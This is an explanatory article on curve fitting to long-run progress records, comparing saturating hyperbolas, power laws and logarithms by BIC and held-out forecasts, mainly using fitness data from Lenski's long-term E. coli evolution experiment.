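# Power-law and hyperbolic fits to long-run progress: what curve fitting can show about whether gains continue

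## Curves that slow down, with and without a ceiling, and how their fits are compared

Curve fitting means choosing an equation and its constants so that the curve runs close to a set of measurements. Researchers use it to summarise long records of progress and sometimes to extend them into the future. Biologists have fitted curves to the fitness of bacteria over tens of thousands of generations, and others have fitted them to world population and to the length of task that AI systems can complete. Progress slows over time in many such records, which raises the question of whether it is approaching a limit.

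A slowdown alone does not show whether progress has a ceiling. Some curves that rise ever more slowly approach a value they never pass, while others eventually pass any value. They differ in functional form, meaning the type of equation, rather than just in parameters, the constants that fitting adjusts. A fitting program finds the best parameters for whatever form the analyst gives it. An analyst who tries only equations that level off will therefore find a ceiling in any slowing record, and the data will affect only how high it is.

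### Six curves

In the table, y is the recorded quantity and t is time (or effort, such as computing power). The slope is the rate at which y rises as t increases. All other letters are positive parameters, except that t₀ can be any date. The same letter can mean different things in different rows.

| Curve | Equation | Slope | Ceiling | Infinite at a finite date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating hyperbola | y = 1 + at/(t + b) | ab/(t + b)² | 1 + a | No |
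| Power law, p between 0 and 1 | y = (1 + ct)^p | pc(1 + ct)^(p − 1) | None | No |
| Logarithm | y = 1 + g ln(1 + ct) | gc/(1 + ct) | None | No |
| Exponential | y = Ae^(rt) | ry | None | No |
| Sigmoid (logistic) | y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | ky(1 − y/L) | L | No |
| Diverging hyperbola | y = b/(T − t) | y²/b | None | Yes, at T |

Writers use the word "hyperbolic" for two of these curves. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) uses "hyperbolic model" for a saturating hyperbola of bacterial fitness, which levels off. Forecasters usually mean the diverging hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the word in this second sense.

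Both curves are called hyperbolas because both come from the graph of 1/x. The saturating hyperbola can be written as (1 + a) − ab/(t + b), so its distance from the ceiling shrinks like 1/(t + b), which follows the part of the graph that flattens out. The diverging hyperbola grows like 1/(T − t), which follows the steep part.

The saturating hyperbola in the table starts at 1. It makes half of its total gain by t = b and nine-tenths by t = 9b, then keeps approaching its ceiling without ever reaching it. Late in the record, doubling t cuts the curve's slope to about a quarter of its previous value.

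A power law slows more gently. In its simplest form, y is a constant times t^p; the version in the table adds 1 inside the bracket so that the curve also starts at 1. Late in the record, each doubling of t multiplies y by about 2^p, which is about 1.41 when p is 0.5 and about 1.07 when p is 0.1. A curve with no ceiling can therefore still grow very slowly. At p = 0.1, t must increase roughly a thousandfold for y to double. If p is above 1, the power law speeds up instead. The logarithm also has no ceiling, but it grows even more slowly in the long run because each late doubling of t adds a fixed amount to y, about 0.69g, instead of multiplying it.

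The other three curves matter because a record can speed up before it slows, or speed up without slowing at all. An exponential has a slope proportional to its height, so it doubles every 0.69/r. A diverging hyperbola has a slope proportional to the square of its height, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve doubles infinitely many times before T. No physical quantity can do that, so even a curve that fits the record well must fail by T at the latest.

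A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that accelerates up to an inflection point, then slows towards a ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains the early growth using the logistic curve, the most common sigmoid. Its slope is proportional to y(1 − y/L), where y is the current value and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the factor (1 − y/L) is close to 1, so the curve grows almost exponentially. The slowdown becomes noticeable only when y is a sizeable fraction of L. The logistic curve's inflection point is at exactly half the ceiling, but other sigmoids can have theirs earlier or later.

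### Curves that agree on the data and part beyond it

Suppose someone measures a quantity at six dates, with a typical error of 0.03 in each reading. The readings below are invented. The three curves are a saturating hyperbola, 1 + 4t/(t + 9), a power law, (1 + t)^0.5, and a logarithm, 1 + 1.6 ln(1 + 0.3t).

| t | Reading | Saturating hyperbola | Power law | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
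| 1 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.24 | 2.26 |
| 5 | 2.42 | 2.43 | 2.45 | 2.47 |
| 10 | none | 3.11 | 3.32 | 3.22 |
| 24 | none | 3.91 | 5.00 | 4.37 |
| 99 | none | 4.67 | 10.00 | 6.48 |

Every curve comes within 0.05 of every reading, and the first two never differ by more than about 0.02 over the range of the readings. At t = 99 the power law is more than twice as high as the hyperbola, which has nearly reached its ceiling of 5. Anyone who plotted only the hyperbola would see an excellent fit and a nearby limit.

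That limit can also move. If the power law is the true curve, a saturating hyperbola drawn through its values at t = 0, 8 and 24 has a ceiling of 9, and a longer record would give a higher one. An estimated ceiling that keeps rising as data are added is a sign that the form is wrong, even though the fit can look good at any single date.

Accelerating curves can also be impossible to tell apart from early data. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of sigmoids that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Those with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical below a height of 0.5, so even unlimited perfect measurements there would not be enough to distinguish them. In a less artificial example, they simulate epidemics in a population with two groups, one of them a tenth of the total. Two versions with different immunity and incubation periods produce the same case curve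 for 18 days, then diverge sharply.

Considering only logistic curves makes it possible in principle to recover the ceiling, but only because the curve is assumed to be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues also drew five noisy readings from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling from them, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages make the method look more accurate than it is, because it confined the ceiling to between 0 and 2 from the start, a range centred on the right answer, and the uncertainty in any single trial was far larger than the averages suggest.

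More broadly, they argue that fitting the past and forecasting are different tasks. A forecast is a fit to a dataset whose missing part is always the future, rather than a random sample.

### Squared error, likelihood and BIC

The simplest measure of fit is squared error, the sum of the squared gaps between the readings and the curve. For the six invented readings, this sum is 0.0029 for the saturating hyperbola, 0.0039 for the power law and 0.0055 for the logarithm. Least squares fitting adjusts the parameters to minimize this sum.

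The same gaps also give each curve's likelihood, which is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of getting these readings if the curve were true. When the errors are independent, have the same typical size and follow a normal distribution, the curve with the smallest squared error also has the greatest likelihood. For the two curves exactly as given above, the readings are exp[(0.0039 − 0.0029)/(2 × 0.03²)], or about 1.7, times as probable under the hyperbola as under the power law, which is weak evidence. If the last reading were 2.45 instead of 2.42, a shift of one typical error, the ratio would be 1.2 in favour of the power law.

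In practice analysts estimate the parameters from the same data that they use to judge the fit, and this favours complicated equations, since an extra parameter can almost always soak up some noise. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for it:

BIC = −2 ln(greatest likelihood) + k ln(n)

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. Lower is better. With 100 observations, each extra parameter has to earn back 4.6 points. If two forms have the same number of parameters the charge cancels, and BIC ranks them just as squared error would. BIC also ignores how flexible an equation is apart from its number of parameters, so two forms with equal k can bend to very different ranges of data and still pay the same.

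A difference in BIC between two curves converts into odds:

odds = exp(difference/2)

A difference of 2 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, a difference of 6 about 20 to 1, and a difference of 10 about 150 to 1. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, describe a difference below 2 as "not worth more than a bare mention" and one above 10 as very strong evidence. Each of these ratios approximates a Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the prior odds, so it equals the final odds only for someone who started with even odds. The approximation is rough, and its error may not vanish however much data one collects, but with enough data the error stops affecting which curve is favored.

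Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, defines the probability derived from these odds as the chance that one model is correct, given that one of the two is. If the true curve is neither, the formula can still give odds of a million to one in favour of whichever candidate lies nearer to the true curve over the observed range. The odds can therefore be read literally only if the true form is at least close to one of the candidates.

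Kass and Raftery also interpret the Bayes factor as a comparison of how well each model predicts every observation from the ones before it. This comparison is meaningful even if none of the models is true, but in a time series the predictions reach only one observation ahead. A curve can therefore score better on them and still predict very poorly at ten times the length of the record.

Whether the errors are independent matters just as much. Suppose two forms have equally many parameters and one has 5% less squared error. With 400 independent readings, the BIC difference is 400 × ln(1/0.95), or about 20.5, and the odds are about 28,500 to 1 in favor of the form with less error. If the readings came in clusters that shared their errors, and carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, the odds would be 2.8 to 1. Shared errors are common in records of progress. Any fault in a sample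 affects every test of that sample, and on a chart of the best result so far, a lucky score stays until something beats it. Raftery notes that BIC can handle many kinds of dependent data, but only if the model describes the dependence, and that the right choice of n is ambiguous in some settings.

When several defensible models fit almost equally well but answer the main question differently, Raftery considers it somewhat arbitrary to pick one. He prefers to report them all, or to average their answers with weights that reflect the evidence for each model. Reporting them all seems more useful for a question about ceilings, because an average of "levels off at 5" and "never levels off" matches neither hypothesis.

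### The held-out test

A more direct check is a held-out test, in which the analyst fits each curve to the earlier data only, extends it over the later dates, and measures the gaps between its predictions and the later readings. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012), which sets out 32 principles for such comparisons, advises against picking the most accurate time-series model by how well it fits the data used to estimate it.

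For the invented series, one more reading at t = 10 would help considerably in distinguishing the hyperbola from the power law, because the two curves differ there by 0.21, seven times the typical error. The power law and the logarithm differ by only 0.10, so telling them apart would take more readings or a later one.

Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, points out that testing on a single split of the data can mislead, because an outlier or a sudden shift in level can let a poor model beat a better one by chance. The usual remedy is to repeat the test from many starting points. Epoch AI does this with an expanding window. It fits the curves to a minimum stretch of data, scores their predictions on everything later, then adds one observation to the fitted stretch and repeats. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, though, so their scores are far from independent.

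The held-out test can identify only the best of the curves compared, and its result applies to the future only if the process that produced the later readings continues to work in the same way. Success over the next fifth of a record is also weak evidence about a stretch ten times as long. An analyst who has already seen the whole record can choose candidate curves that suit its later part, even if the software fits them only to the earlier part. Testing a curve on readings taken after its publication avoids this last problem.

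## Fifty thousand generations of E. coli: the power law against the hyperbola

A slowing record is easiest to test for a ceiling when conditions stay the same and researchers can remeasure any part of it. Both are true of the long-term evolution experiment, or LTEE, which the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Lenski meant to run it for 2,000 generations, about ten months, as he writes in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*. It has now passed 80,000, according to *The Forever Experiment*. One of his original questions was whether fitness improves indefinitely or eventually reaches a limit.

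### Twelve flasks and a freezer

All twelve populations descend from one ancestral strain. Every day a researcher moves 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium, and the bacteria grow a hundredfold until they run out of glucose. Growing a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂(100)), so each population gains roughly 500 generations every 75 days. Lenski kept the glucose scarce so that the cells would be too sparse to affect each other much through their waste products. Otherwise a strain's success could depend heavily on which rivals were common, and a single fitness value would not describe the strain.

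Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population. The cells survive freezing, so researchers can thaw bacteria from generations 5,000 and 50,000 and test both in the same week.

The test is a race. Researchers mix an evolved population with the ancestor in the experiment's own medium and count both before and after a day's growth. A harmless genetic marker makes one competitor's colonies red and the other's white. Relative fitness is the ratio of their growth rates:

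w = ln(A_final/A_initial) / ln(B_final/B_initial)

where A is the density of the evolved population and B that of the ancestor. The ancestor's own fitness is therefore 1. If the two start in equal numbers and w is 1.7, the evolved cells multiply about 180-fold while the ancestor multiplies about 21-fold.

### Two ceilings, both passed

In 1991, Lenski and three co-authors fitted a saturating hyperbola to fitness over the first 2,000 generations. *Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification* (Lenski and Travisano 1995, first published in 1994) extended the record to 10,000 generations and used the same form. By then average fitness had risen by 0.48, most of it early. Fitness rose by 0.108 per thousand generations between generations 1,000 and 2,000, but by only 0.008 per thousand (standard error 0.004) between generations 5,000 and 10,000.

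They concluded that the bacteria had "run out of ways" to become much better adapted, meaning that any further major improvements, of more than a few percent each, either did not exist or were out of evolution's reach. Small improvements were still possible, and these can add up. A gain of 0.008 per thousand generations, if it continued for another 40,000 generations, would add 0.32, two-thirds of the gain from the first 10,000.

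Barrick reports in *Limits to predicting evolution* that the populations had passed the 2,000-generation curve's ceiling by generation 10,000 and later passed the 10,000-generation curve's ceiling. Wiser, a biologist in Lenski's laboratory, said in Nautilus' *Can Life Ever Be Perfectly Adapted to Its Environment?* (2016) that by the time researchers had enough data to calculate a limit, the newest generations were already above it.

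If fitness followed a slowing curve without a ceiling, hyperbolas fitted to it would still have ceilings, and these would rise as the record grew. The power law that Wiser's group later fitted to the full record is such a curve. A hyperbola through its values at generations 0, 1,000 and 2,000 has a ceiling of about 1.41, which the power law passes near generation 7,300. A hyperbola through its values at generations 0, 5,000 and 10,000 has a ceiling of about 1.61, which the power law passes near generation 28,000. Fitting by least squares to every reading would give different ceilings, but they would also rise.

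Long before the full record existed, Sibani, Brandt and Alstrøm (1998) proposed a curve without a ceiling. In *Evolution and extinction dynamics in rugged fitness landscapes*, they argued on theoretical grounds that fitness in a constant environment should rise with the logarithm of time. They replotted the first 10,000 generations of a single LTEE population, taken from Lenski and Travisano's paper, against the logarithm of time and found roughly a straight line. They did not compare its fit with the hyperbola's. Both curves describe those 10,000 generations reasonably well and differ mainly in their predictions for later generations.

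### The 2013 comparison

Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared the hyperbola with a power law in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations* (2013). Wiser's *An Analysis of Fitness in Long-Term Asexual Evolution Experiments* (2015) reprints the paper with its methods.

They first checked whether fitness was still rising. They ran 108 competitions between a bacterium from generation 40,000 and samples of nine populations from generations 40,000 and 50,000. Average fitness rose by 3.0% over those 10,000 generations, and six of the nine populations improved significantly.

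To find the shape of the curve, they competed samples from up to 41 time points in each population against the ancestor. Three of the twelve series stop early. One population stopped forming reliable colonies after generation 4,000 and another after generation 30,000. A third evolved to feed on citrate, another ingredient of the medium, and its fitness readings end at generation 32,000. The average over the last 18,000 generations therefore covers nine populations.

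The two candidates were a saturating hyperbola and a power law, each with two adjustable parameters and a starting value of 1. Both fitted the average fitness readings very well, with a correlation of 0.969 for the hyperbola and 0.986 for the power law. Their BIC scores, which weigh fit against the number of parameters, translate to odds of about 30 million to one in favour of the power law. The power law also did better when the team left out the three incomplete populations, and again when they left out the six populations that had evolved much higher mutation rates.

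Lenski and colleagues' best fits to average fitness (w) are w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431) for the hyperbola and w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950 for the power law, with t in generations. Under the hyperbola, fitness therefore has a ceiling of about 1.70, and half of the total gain occurs by generation 4,431.

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law | Power law minus hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.371 | 1.366 | −0.005 |
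| 10,000 | 1.486 | 1.457 | −0.029 |
| 20,000 | 1.574 | 1.555 | −0.019 |
| 30,000 | 1.611 | 1.615 | +0.005 |
| 50,000 | 1.644 | 1.695 | +0.051 |

The curves cross twice, near generations 4,500 and 28,000, and between the crossings they differ by at most about 0.03. At generation 50,000 the power law is just below the hyperbola's ceiling, which it passes near generation 52,000. In 2013, average fitness had not clearly risen above 1.70, so the case against the ceiling depended on the shape of the curve.

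The gap between the curves is widest near the start, around generation 800, where the power law is about 0.06 higher, slightly more than its lead at generation 50,000. A single hyperbola cannot rise as fast as the power law at first and still gain as much later. Wiser found that the power law fitted better in the early, middle and late parts of the record. Some of the 30 million to one ratio therefore comes from the first few thousand generations, where a poor fit is evidence against this particular hyperbola but little evidence about whether fitness has a ceiling.

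The forecasting test gives more direct evidence about whether fitness has a ceiling. When the team fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the hyperbola predicted values well below the later measurements, while the power law predicted them accurately. They repeated this with the first 5,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 40,000 generations. The earlier the cut-off, the further the hyperbola's predictions fell short, while every power law stayed close to the one fitted to all 50,000 generations.

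The team already had the whole record when they ran this test, so the hyperbola's earlier failures are better evidence. Researchers chose the hyperbola in 1991 and again in 1994, before they had seen the later measurements, and its ceiling was too low both times.

### Slow growth without a limit

The fitted power law reaches a fitness of 2 at about generation 286,000, after nearly 120 years of daily transfers, and a fitness of 3 at about generation 20 million, after more than 8,000 years.

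Wiser and his co-authors extended the power law much further, to 2.5 billion generations of bacteria, by imagining 50,000 successive generations of scientists who each oversaw 50,000 generations. By then the power law gives a fitness of about 4.7, so they checked whether any bacterium could grow that fast. In this medium the ancestor waits about 90 minutes before it starts growing and then doubles every 55 minutes. They calculated that evolved cells with no waiting period would need to double about every 23 minutes to reach a fitness of 4.7. In the roughly three hours before the glucose ran out, the evolved cells would double about 7.6 times and the ancestor about 1.6 times. A 23-minute doubling time is fast for cells that must build most of their components from simple ingredients, but some species double in ten minutes in rich media.

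This check shows that the extrapolation is not absurd, but it doesn't show that the extrapolation is right, because a curve that levelled off at 3 would also pass. The paper acknowledges that physical limits on growth might eventually matter, and that harmful mutations might eventually cancel the beneficial ones.

The figure of 4.7 is also sensitive to the exponent. For the six populations that kept the ancestral mutation rate, Wiser's estimates imply an average exponent of about 0.083, with a 95% interval from about 0.072 to 0.094. Between generation 50,000 and generation 2.5 billion, fitness grows by a factor of about 2.8 if the exponent is 0.095 and about 2.5 if it is 0.083.

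Whether fitness has "no upper limit" also depends on how one measures it. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, distinguish the ratio of the two competitors' growth, which the LTEE uses, from the difference in their growth over a daily cycle, which other evolution experiments report. They show that the two measures can rank mutants differently. The difference, ln(A_final/A_initial) − ln(B_final/B_initial), has an upper limit in a one-day competition. If the competitors start in equal numbers and the total grows a hundredfold, the evolved cells can multiply at most about 200-fold. As long as none of the ancestor's cells die, the difference cannot exceed ln(200), or about 5.3, however much the evolved cells improve. It is about 2.1 when the ratio is 1.7, and about 4.2 when the ratio is 4.7. The ratio has no such limit, because the ancestor's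 growth can shrink towards zero.

### Thirty million to one

Both equations have two parameters, so the odds depend only on how closely each curve fits. Squaring the published correlations suggests that the hyperbola left about 6.1% of the variation in average fitness unexplained and the power law about 2.8%, a ratio of 2.2. If the 41 averages had independent errors of equal size, the odds would be this ratio raised to the power 41/2, or about 10 million to one. Rounding in the correlations could explain why this is lower than 30 million to one.

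The exponent of 41/2 is the weak point because it is justified only if each time point is separate evidence. The laboratory tested all the samples from a given population at the same time and ran each series twice, so a fault in one day's medium or in the ancestor's culture could affect a whole series. Lasting differences between the populations also create shared errors. Lenski and Travisano found that differences in fitness persisted for thousands of generations, so a population above the average curve at one time point was likely to be above it at the next.

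If shared errors left the readings with half as much information as the same number of independent ones, the odds would fall to the square root of 30 million, or about 5,500 to one. With a quarter of the information, they would be about 74 to one, and with a tenth, they would be less than 6 to one. The published summary doesn't give enough information to tell which of these is closest to the truth. The odds would still favor the power law in every case, but "30 million" suggests much more certainty than the data can support.

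The readings also differ in precision, because when one competitor is much fitter, few of the other's colonies remain to count. In a population that Wiser examined closely, the relative scatter between repeated assays grew over the generations, so the late readings, which matter most for the ceiling, were the noisiest.

### Averages and single populations

The average of several curves can have a shape that none of them has. In psychologists' studies of practice, for example, the time people needed for a task seemed to fall as a power of the number of attempts. In *The Power Law Repealed*, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) reanalysed unaveraged data from 475 people. An exponential, which approaches its final level much faster, fitted every unaveraged data set better than a power law did, and averaging biased the comparison towards the power law.

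If each person's remaining room for improvement shrinks as e^(−rt), and the rate r varies between people according to an exponential distribution with mean c, the average over everyone is exactly 1/(1 + ct). This is a power law because slow learners account for most of the remaining room later in the curve.

Something similar could have happened in the LTEE. Suppose half the populations followed the hyperbola 1 + 0.792t/(t + 1500) and the other half followed 1 + 1.12t/(t + 40,000). Every population would have a ceiling, yet their average would stay within 0.01 of the fitted power law from generation 2,000 to generation 50,000, and within 0.025 before that.

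The real populations were too similar for this, though. At generation 10,000 the two invented groups would have fitnesses of about 1.69 and 1.22, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.23. Lenski and Travisano measured a standard deviation of 0.05. A less extreme mixture could still have changed the shape of the average curve slightly, but it could not have made twelve ordinary hyperbolas average to this power law.

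Fitting each population separately avoids averaging across flasks. In six of the twelve populations, Wiser found odds above 10 in favour of the power law. The other six did not strongly favour either curve. If hyperbolas had produced the data, a Bayes factor of 10 or more for the power law should turn up in at most one population in ten, and the chance of six or more out of twelve would be about one in 2,000. This is only a rough guide, since shared errors inflate these odds too. It is still better evidence than the odds of 30 million to one, because it treats each population as a separate case.

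Fitness in a single population rises in steps, so neither curve can describe it exactly. Lenski and Travisano measured one population every 100 generations over the first 2,000 and found that three jumps fit the data very well. The steps occur because a new beneficial mutation is too rare to affect average fitness for a long time, then spreads quickly. Sparse sampling and averaging smooth out the steps, so both curves describe only the overall trend.

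### Other curves that fit

The 2013 comparison included only the power law and the hyperbola. *Record dynamics of evolving metastable systems* (2020) returns to the logarithm, plotting the 50,000-generation data against the logarithm of time and describing the trend as clearly logarithmic. The data can hardly distinguish a logarithmic curve from the power law. For example, 1 + 0.1477 ln(1 + 0.00219t), with t in generations, stays within 0.02 of the fitted power law over all 50,000 generations. Both curves rise without limit, so neither implies a ceiling, but their forecasts differ considerably.

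A curve with a ceiling can come just as close. One such curve is the average of the two invented groups, 1 + 0.396t/(t + 1500) + 0.56t/(t + 40,000). If every population followed it, the populations would not have to differ from each other, which would be consistent with the small spread that Lenski and Travisano measured. Fitness would have a fast component and a slow one, with a combined ceiling of about 1.96.

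| Generation | Fitted hyperbola | Fitted power law | Logarithm | Two hyperbolas added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.486 | 1.457 | 1.462 | 1.456 |
| 50,000 | 1.644 | 1.695 | 1.695 | 1.696 |
| 100,000 | 1.671 | 1.810 | 1.797 | 1.790 |
| 286,000 | 1.690 | 2.000 | 1.951 | 1.885 |
| 2.5 billion | 1.701 | 4.736 | 3.292 | 1.956 |

The two-part curve has four parameters instead of two, and with 41 readings the BIC penalty for the extra two is about 7.4 points. That penalty is a reason to prefer the power law as a summary, especially since Wiser and his co-authors could also derive a power law from an evolutionary model, but it is a weak reason to rule out a ceiling. The 2013 data are strong evidence against a single hyperbola that levels off at 1.70, though they cannot exclude a slower approach to a ceiling near 2. Even at generation 100,000, the two-part curve and the power law would differ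 by only 0.02.

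## Testing both curves on ten thousand later generations

The power law and hyperbola that Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski published in 2013 give different forecasts for generations that nobody had yet measured. The populations reached generation 50,000 in February 2010, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*. At their usual pace, they would have reached 60,000 around March 2014, about three months after the paper came out, so the bacteria later used to test the curves probably did not exist yet. Lenski and colleagues reported the results in 2015.

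### Measuring gains of a few percent

Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the power law rises by 3.9% and the hyperbola by 1.3%. To tell the curves apart, the team had to measure average gains to within about one percentage point.

The usual one-day competition against the ancestor is poorly suited to this test because an evolved population with a relative fitness of 1.7 outnumbers the ancestor by more than eight to one after a day. A longer competition would make the imbalance worse. After three days the ratio would be nearly 400 to one, and a plate with a few hundred colonies would hold about one from the ancestor.

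The team therefore replaced the ancestor with a strain from generation 40,000 of one of the populations. All the samples were close to this strain in fitness, so the competitions could run for three days, which gave small advantages time to build up. A strain that is 5% fitter outnumbers its competitor by about 1.25 to one after one day and about two to one after three.

Using a fitter competitor does not by itself make fitness measurements more precise. In *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*, Wiser and Lenski (2015) raced samples spanning 50,000 generations of one population against both the ancestor and a fitter strain from generation 5,000. In one-day races over that whole range, the fitter strain gave no more precise results than the ancestor. The 2015 test of the two curves had an advantage because it compared only late samples, all of them similar to the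 competitor.

Single measurements of one population's gain over 10,000 generations typically varied by 3 to 8 percentage points between repeats, more than the gain itself. Averaging 40 repeats cuts an error of 4.5 points to about 0.7. Lenski and colleagues ran 42 rounds of 27 races, covering nine populations at three generations, for a total of 1,134 races. Twenty coauthors ran one round each, and Wiser ran the other 22. Eight races failed, and the team discarded 13 extreme results.

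They left out the three populations whose series also stop early in the 2013 data: Ara−2 and Ara+6, which no longer form reliable colonies, and Ara−3, which feeds on citrate. (The labels show which colour marker a population started with.)

Changing the competitor also requires an assumption, called transitivity, because the 2013 curves describe fitness relative to the ancestor. If strain B is 1.66 times as fit as the ancestor and strain C is 1.05 times as fit as B, then C should be 1.05 × 1.66 times as fit as the ancestor. This can fail when strains interact in ways other than competing for the same food. It seems to hold here, since Wiser and Lenski got virtually identical fitness curves from their two competitors after rescaling. In the 2015 data, the nine populations' fitness at generation 60,000 had a correlation of 0.82 with the predictions of their individual 2013 power laws. Four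 populations were above their predictions and five were below.

### Predictions and results

Each p-value in this table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the curve's prediction were exactly right.

| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law | Observed | p, hyperbola | p, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0.006 | 0.54 |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.002 | 0.08 |
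| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% | <0.0001 | 0.035 |

The bacteria were still improving. Average fitness rose in all nine populations between generations 40,000 and 50,000, and again between 50,000 and 60,000. If fitness had stopped changing, chance would produce this pattern about once in ten million tries.

The hyperbola failed badly. Its value at generation 40,000 is 1.631, and a gain of 5.1% from there takes average fitness to 1.714, just above the curve's ceiling of 1.701. The bacteria would then have passed the ceiling of a third hyperbola in this experiment, after those of 1991 and 1994. But a gain at the low end of the 95% interval, about 4.0%, would leave fitness just under the ceiling.

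Only the second row of the table tests a true forecast. Wiser's group had fitted both curves to readings up to generation 50,000, so their data already included the first interval, though the 2015 team measured it again much more precisely. The second row alone still counts against the hyperbola, since the observed gain from generation 50,000 to 60,000 was five times the hyperbola's prediction.

### The power law's errors

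The power law also predicted too small a gain over the full 20,000 generations. Its prediction of 3.9% falls just below the 95% interval for the average gain, which runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. However, the test does not account for error in that prediction, which is based on parameters that Wiser's group had estimated from noisy readings. Allowing for uncertainty in those parameters would weaken the evidence against the power law, perhaps enough to make the gap unremarkable, but the hyperbola would still fail the test.

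If the true gain was 5.1%, changing the power law's parameters would not easily make it match. Late in the record, the predicted gain depends almost entirely on the exponent, which would have to rise from 0.095 to about 0.12. A power law with that exponent that still passed through 1.695 at generation 50,000 would reach only 1.29 at generation 5,000, well below the fitted curve's 1.37.

The expected slowdown did not appear either. The power law predicts that the second 10,000 generations should bring a gain 0.39 percentage points smaller than the first, but the observed gain was 0.29 points larger. This difference from the prediction is not statistically significant (p = 0.42). The populations varied so much that the change in gain has a standard error of about 0.8 points, twice the predicted slowdown. A test of nine populations would therefore detect the predicted slowdown less than one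 time in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take nearly 300 populations.

Lenski and colleagues argue that any replacement for the power law should slow down less than it does, and that their data therefore do not support a model with an upper bound. The data certainly do not call for a bound, but they do not rule out a distant one. Consider the following curve, with t in generations:

w = 1 + 0.459t/(t + 1600) + 1.04t/(t + 150,000)

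The curve stays within 0.02 of the 2013 power law over the first 50,000 generations, has a ceiling of about 2.5, and rises by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. Its constants were chosen with the result already known, so this is not a successful forecast, but it shows that a gain of 5.1% is compatible with a ceiling.

A different kind of power law also comes close. Fink and Manhart, who reanalysed the 2013 data to see whether the choice of fitness measure affects the trend, fitted a power law to the gain in fitness instead of to fitness itself:

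w = 1 + (0.000007t)^0.30

Their curve, fitted only to data up to generation 50,000, rises by 5.2% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. It implies a fitness of about 20 after 2.5 billion generations, compared with 4.7 under the 2013 power law. So even if fitness follows a power law, knowing that is not enough to determine a long-range forecast.

The 2015 test was strong evidence against a particular ceiling but only modest evidence for the 2013 power law. News coverage went further, with Williams (2015) reporting in *Constant Evolution* that the prediction of endless adaptation was "holding true". The paper's abstract has a more careful conclusion, that adaptation can continue "indefinitely—or at least for a long time".

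### Differences among the populations

Fitness trajectories varied among the nine populations. A typical pair differed in fitness by several percent, about as much as the average population gained in 20,000 generations.

Three of the nine populations, Ara−1, Ara−4 and Ara+3, had evolved mutation rates roughly 100 times higher than the ancestor's. Over the whole experiment they had gained fitness faster than the others, and they were the three fittest at every generation tested. Their advantage was less clear between generations 40,000 and 60,000, when they gained 5.9% on average against 4.7% for the other six, and a single slow population accounts for about 40% of that gap. High mutation rates also do not explain why the power law predicted too little, because the other six also averaged more than the 3.9% it predicted.

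The slow population was Ara+1. It was at least 4% less fit than any other population at every generation tested, and it had the smallest gain, 2.5% over the 20,000 generations. Nearly all of this gain came in the first half. From generation 50,000 to 60,000, its measured gain was 0.2%, indistinguishable from zero. If beneficial mutations simply help less as fitness rises, the least fit population should have improved fastest.

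Lenski and colleagues conjecture that Ara+1's unusual mutations are responsible. A piece of DNA that copies itself into new places in the genome had become very active in this population. Such insertions tend to disrupt whole genes, so the early ones may have helped while leaving fewer opportunities for later refinement. Whatever the cause, Ara+1 may have come close to its own limit while the average kept rising.

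But a pause in one population is not good evidence of a limit. Ara+4 gained only 0.9% between generations 40,000 and 50,000, which was not statistically significant, then 5.2% over the next 10,000, the largest gain of any population in that interval. The team found no sign that it had evolved a higher mutation rate. Ara−4 similarly gained 0.6% and then 4.1%. Some of this contrast could be noise, since underestimating fitness at generation 50,000 would lower the first gain and raise the second, but the measurement errors are too small to explain most of it.

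A curve fitted to average fitness hides the variation among individual populations. The 2013 power law's correlation of 0.986 was with average fitness at each time point. When Fink and Manhart instead compared their power law with the readings from individual populations, they found a correlation of 0.837, against 0.826 for the hyperbola. The power law still fits better, but both curves leave about 30% of the variation in the individual readings unexplained.

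Fink and Manhart found that the ratio and the difference in growth rank the populations differently at almost every time point and give a different fittest population overall, although the long-term trend of the average is the same under both.

Higher relative fitness means that the bacteria have become better competitors, but they don't do better in every respect. *The stagnation paradox* points out that evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows in its own flask.

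### The population that found another food

After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in Ara−3 began to feed on citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot do when oxygen is present. Citrate had been in the medium since the first day because it helps cells take up iron, and it was much more concentrated than glucose. Barrick notes that the ability took about 15 years to appear and remained unique to one of the twelve populations.

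This population lies outside the forecast partly because of how researchers measure fitness. Its success in a competition depends strongly on how dense the culture is and how common each competitor is, so a single number no longer describes its fitness.

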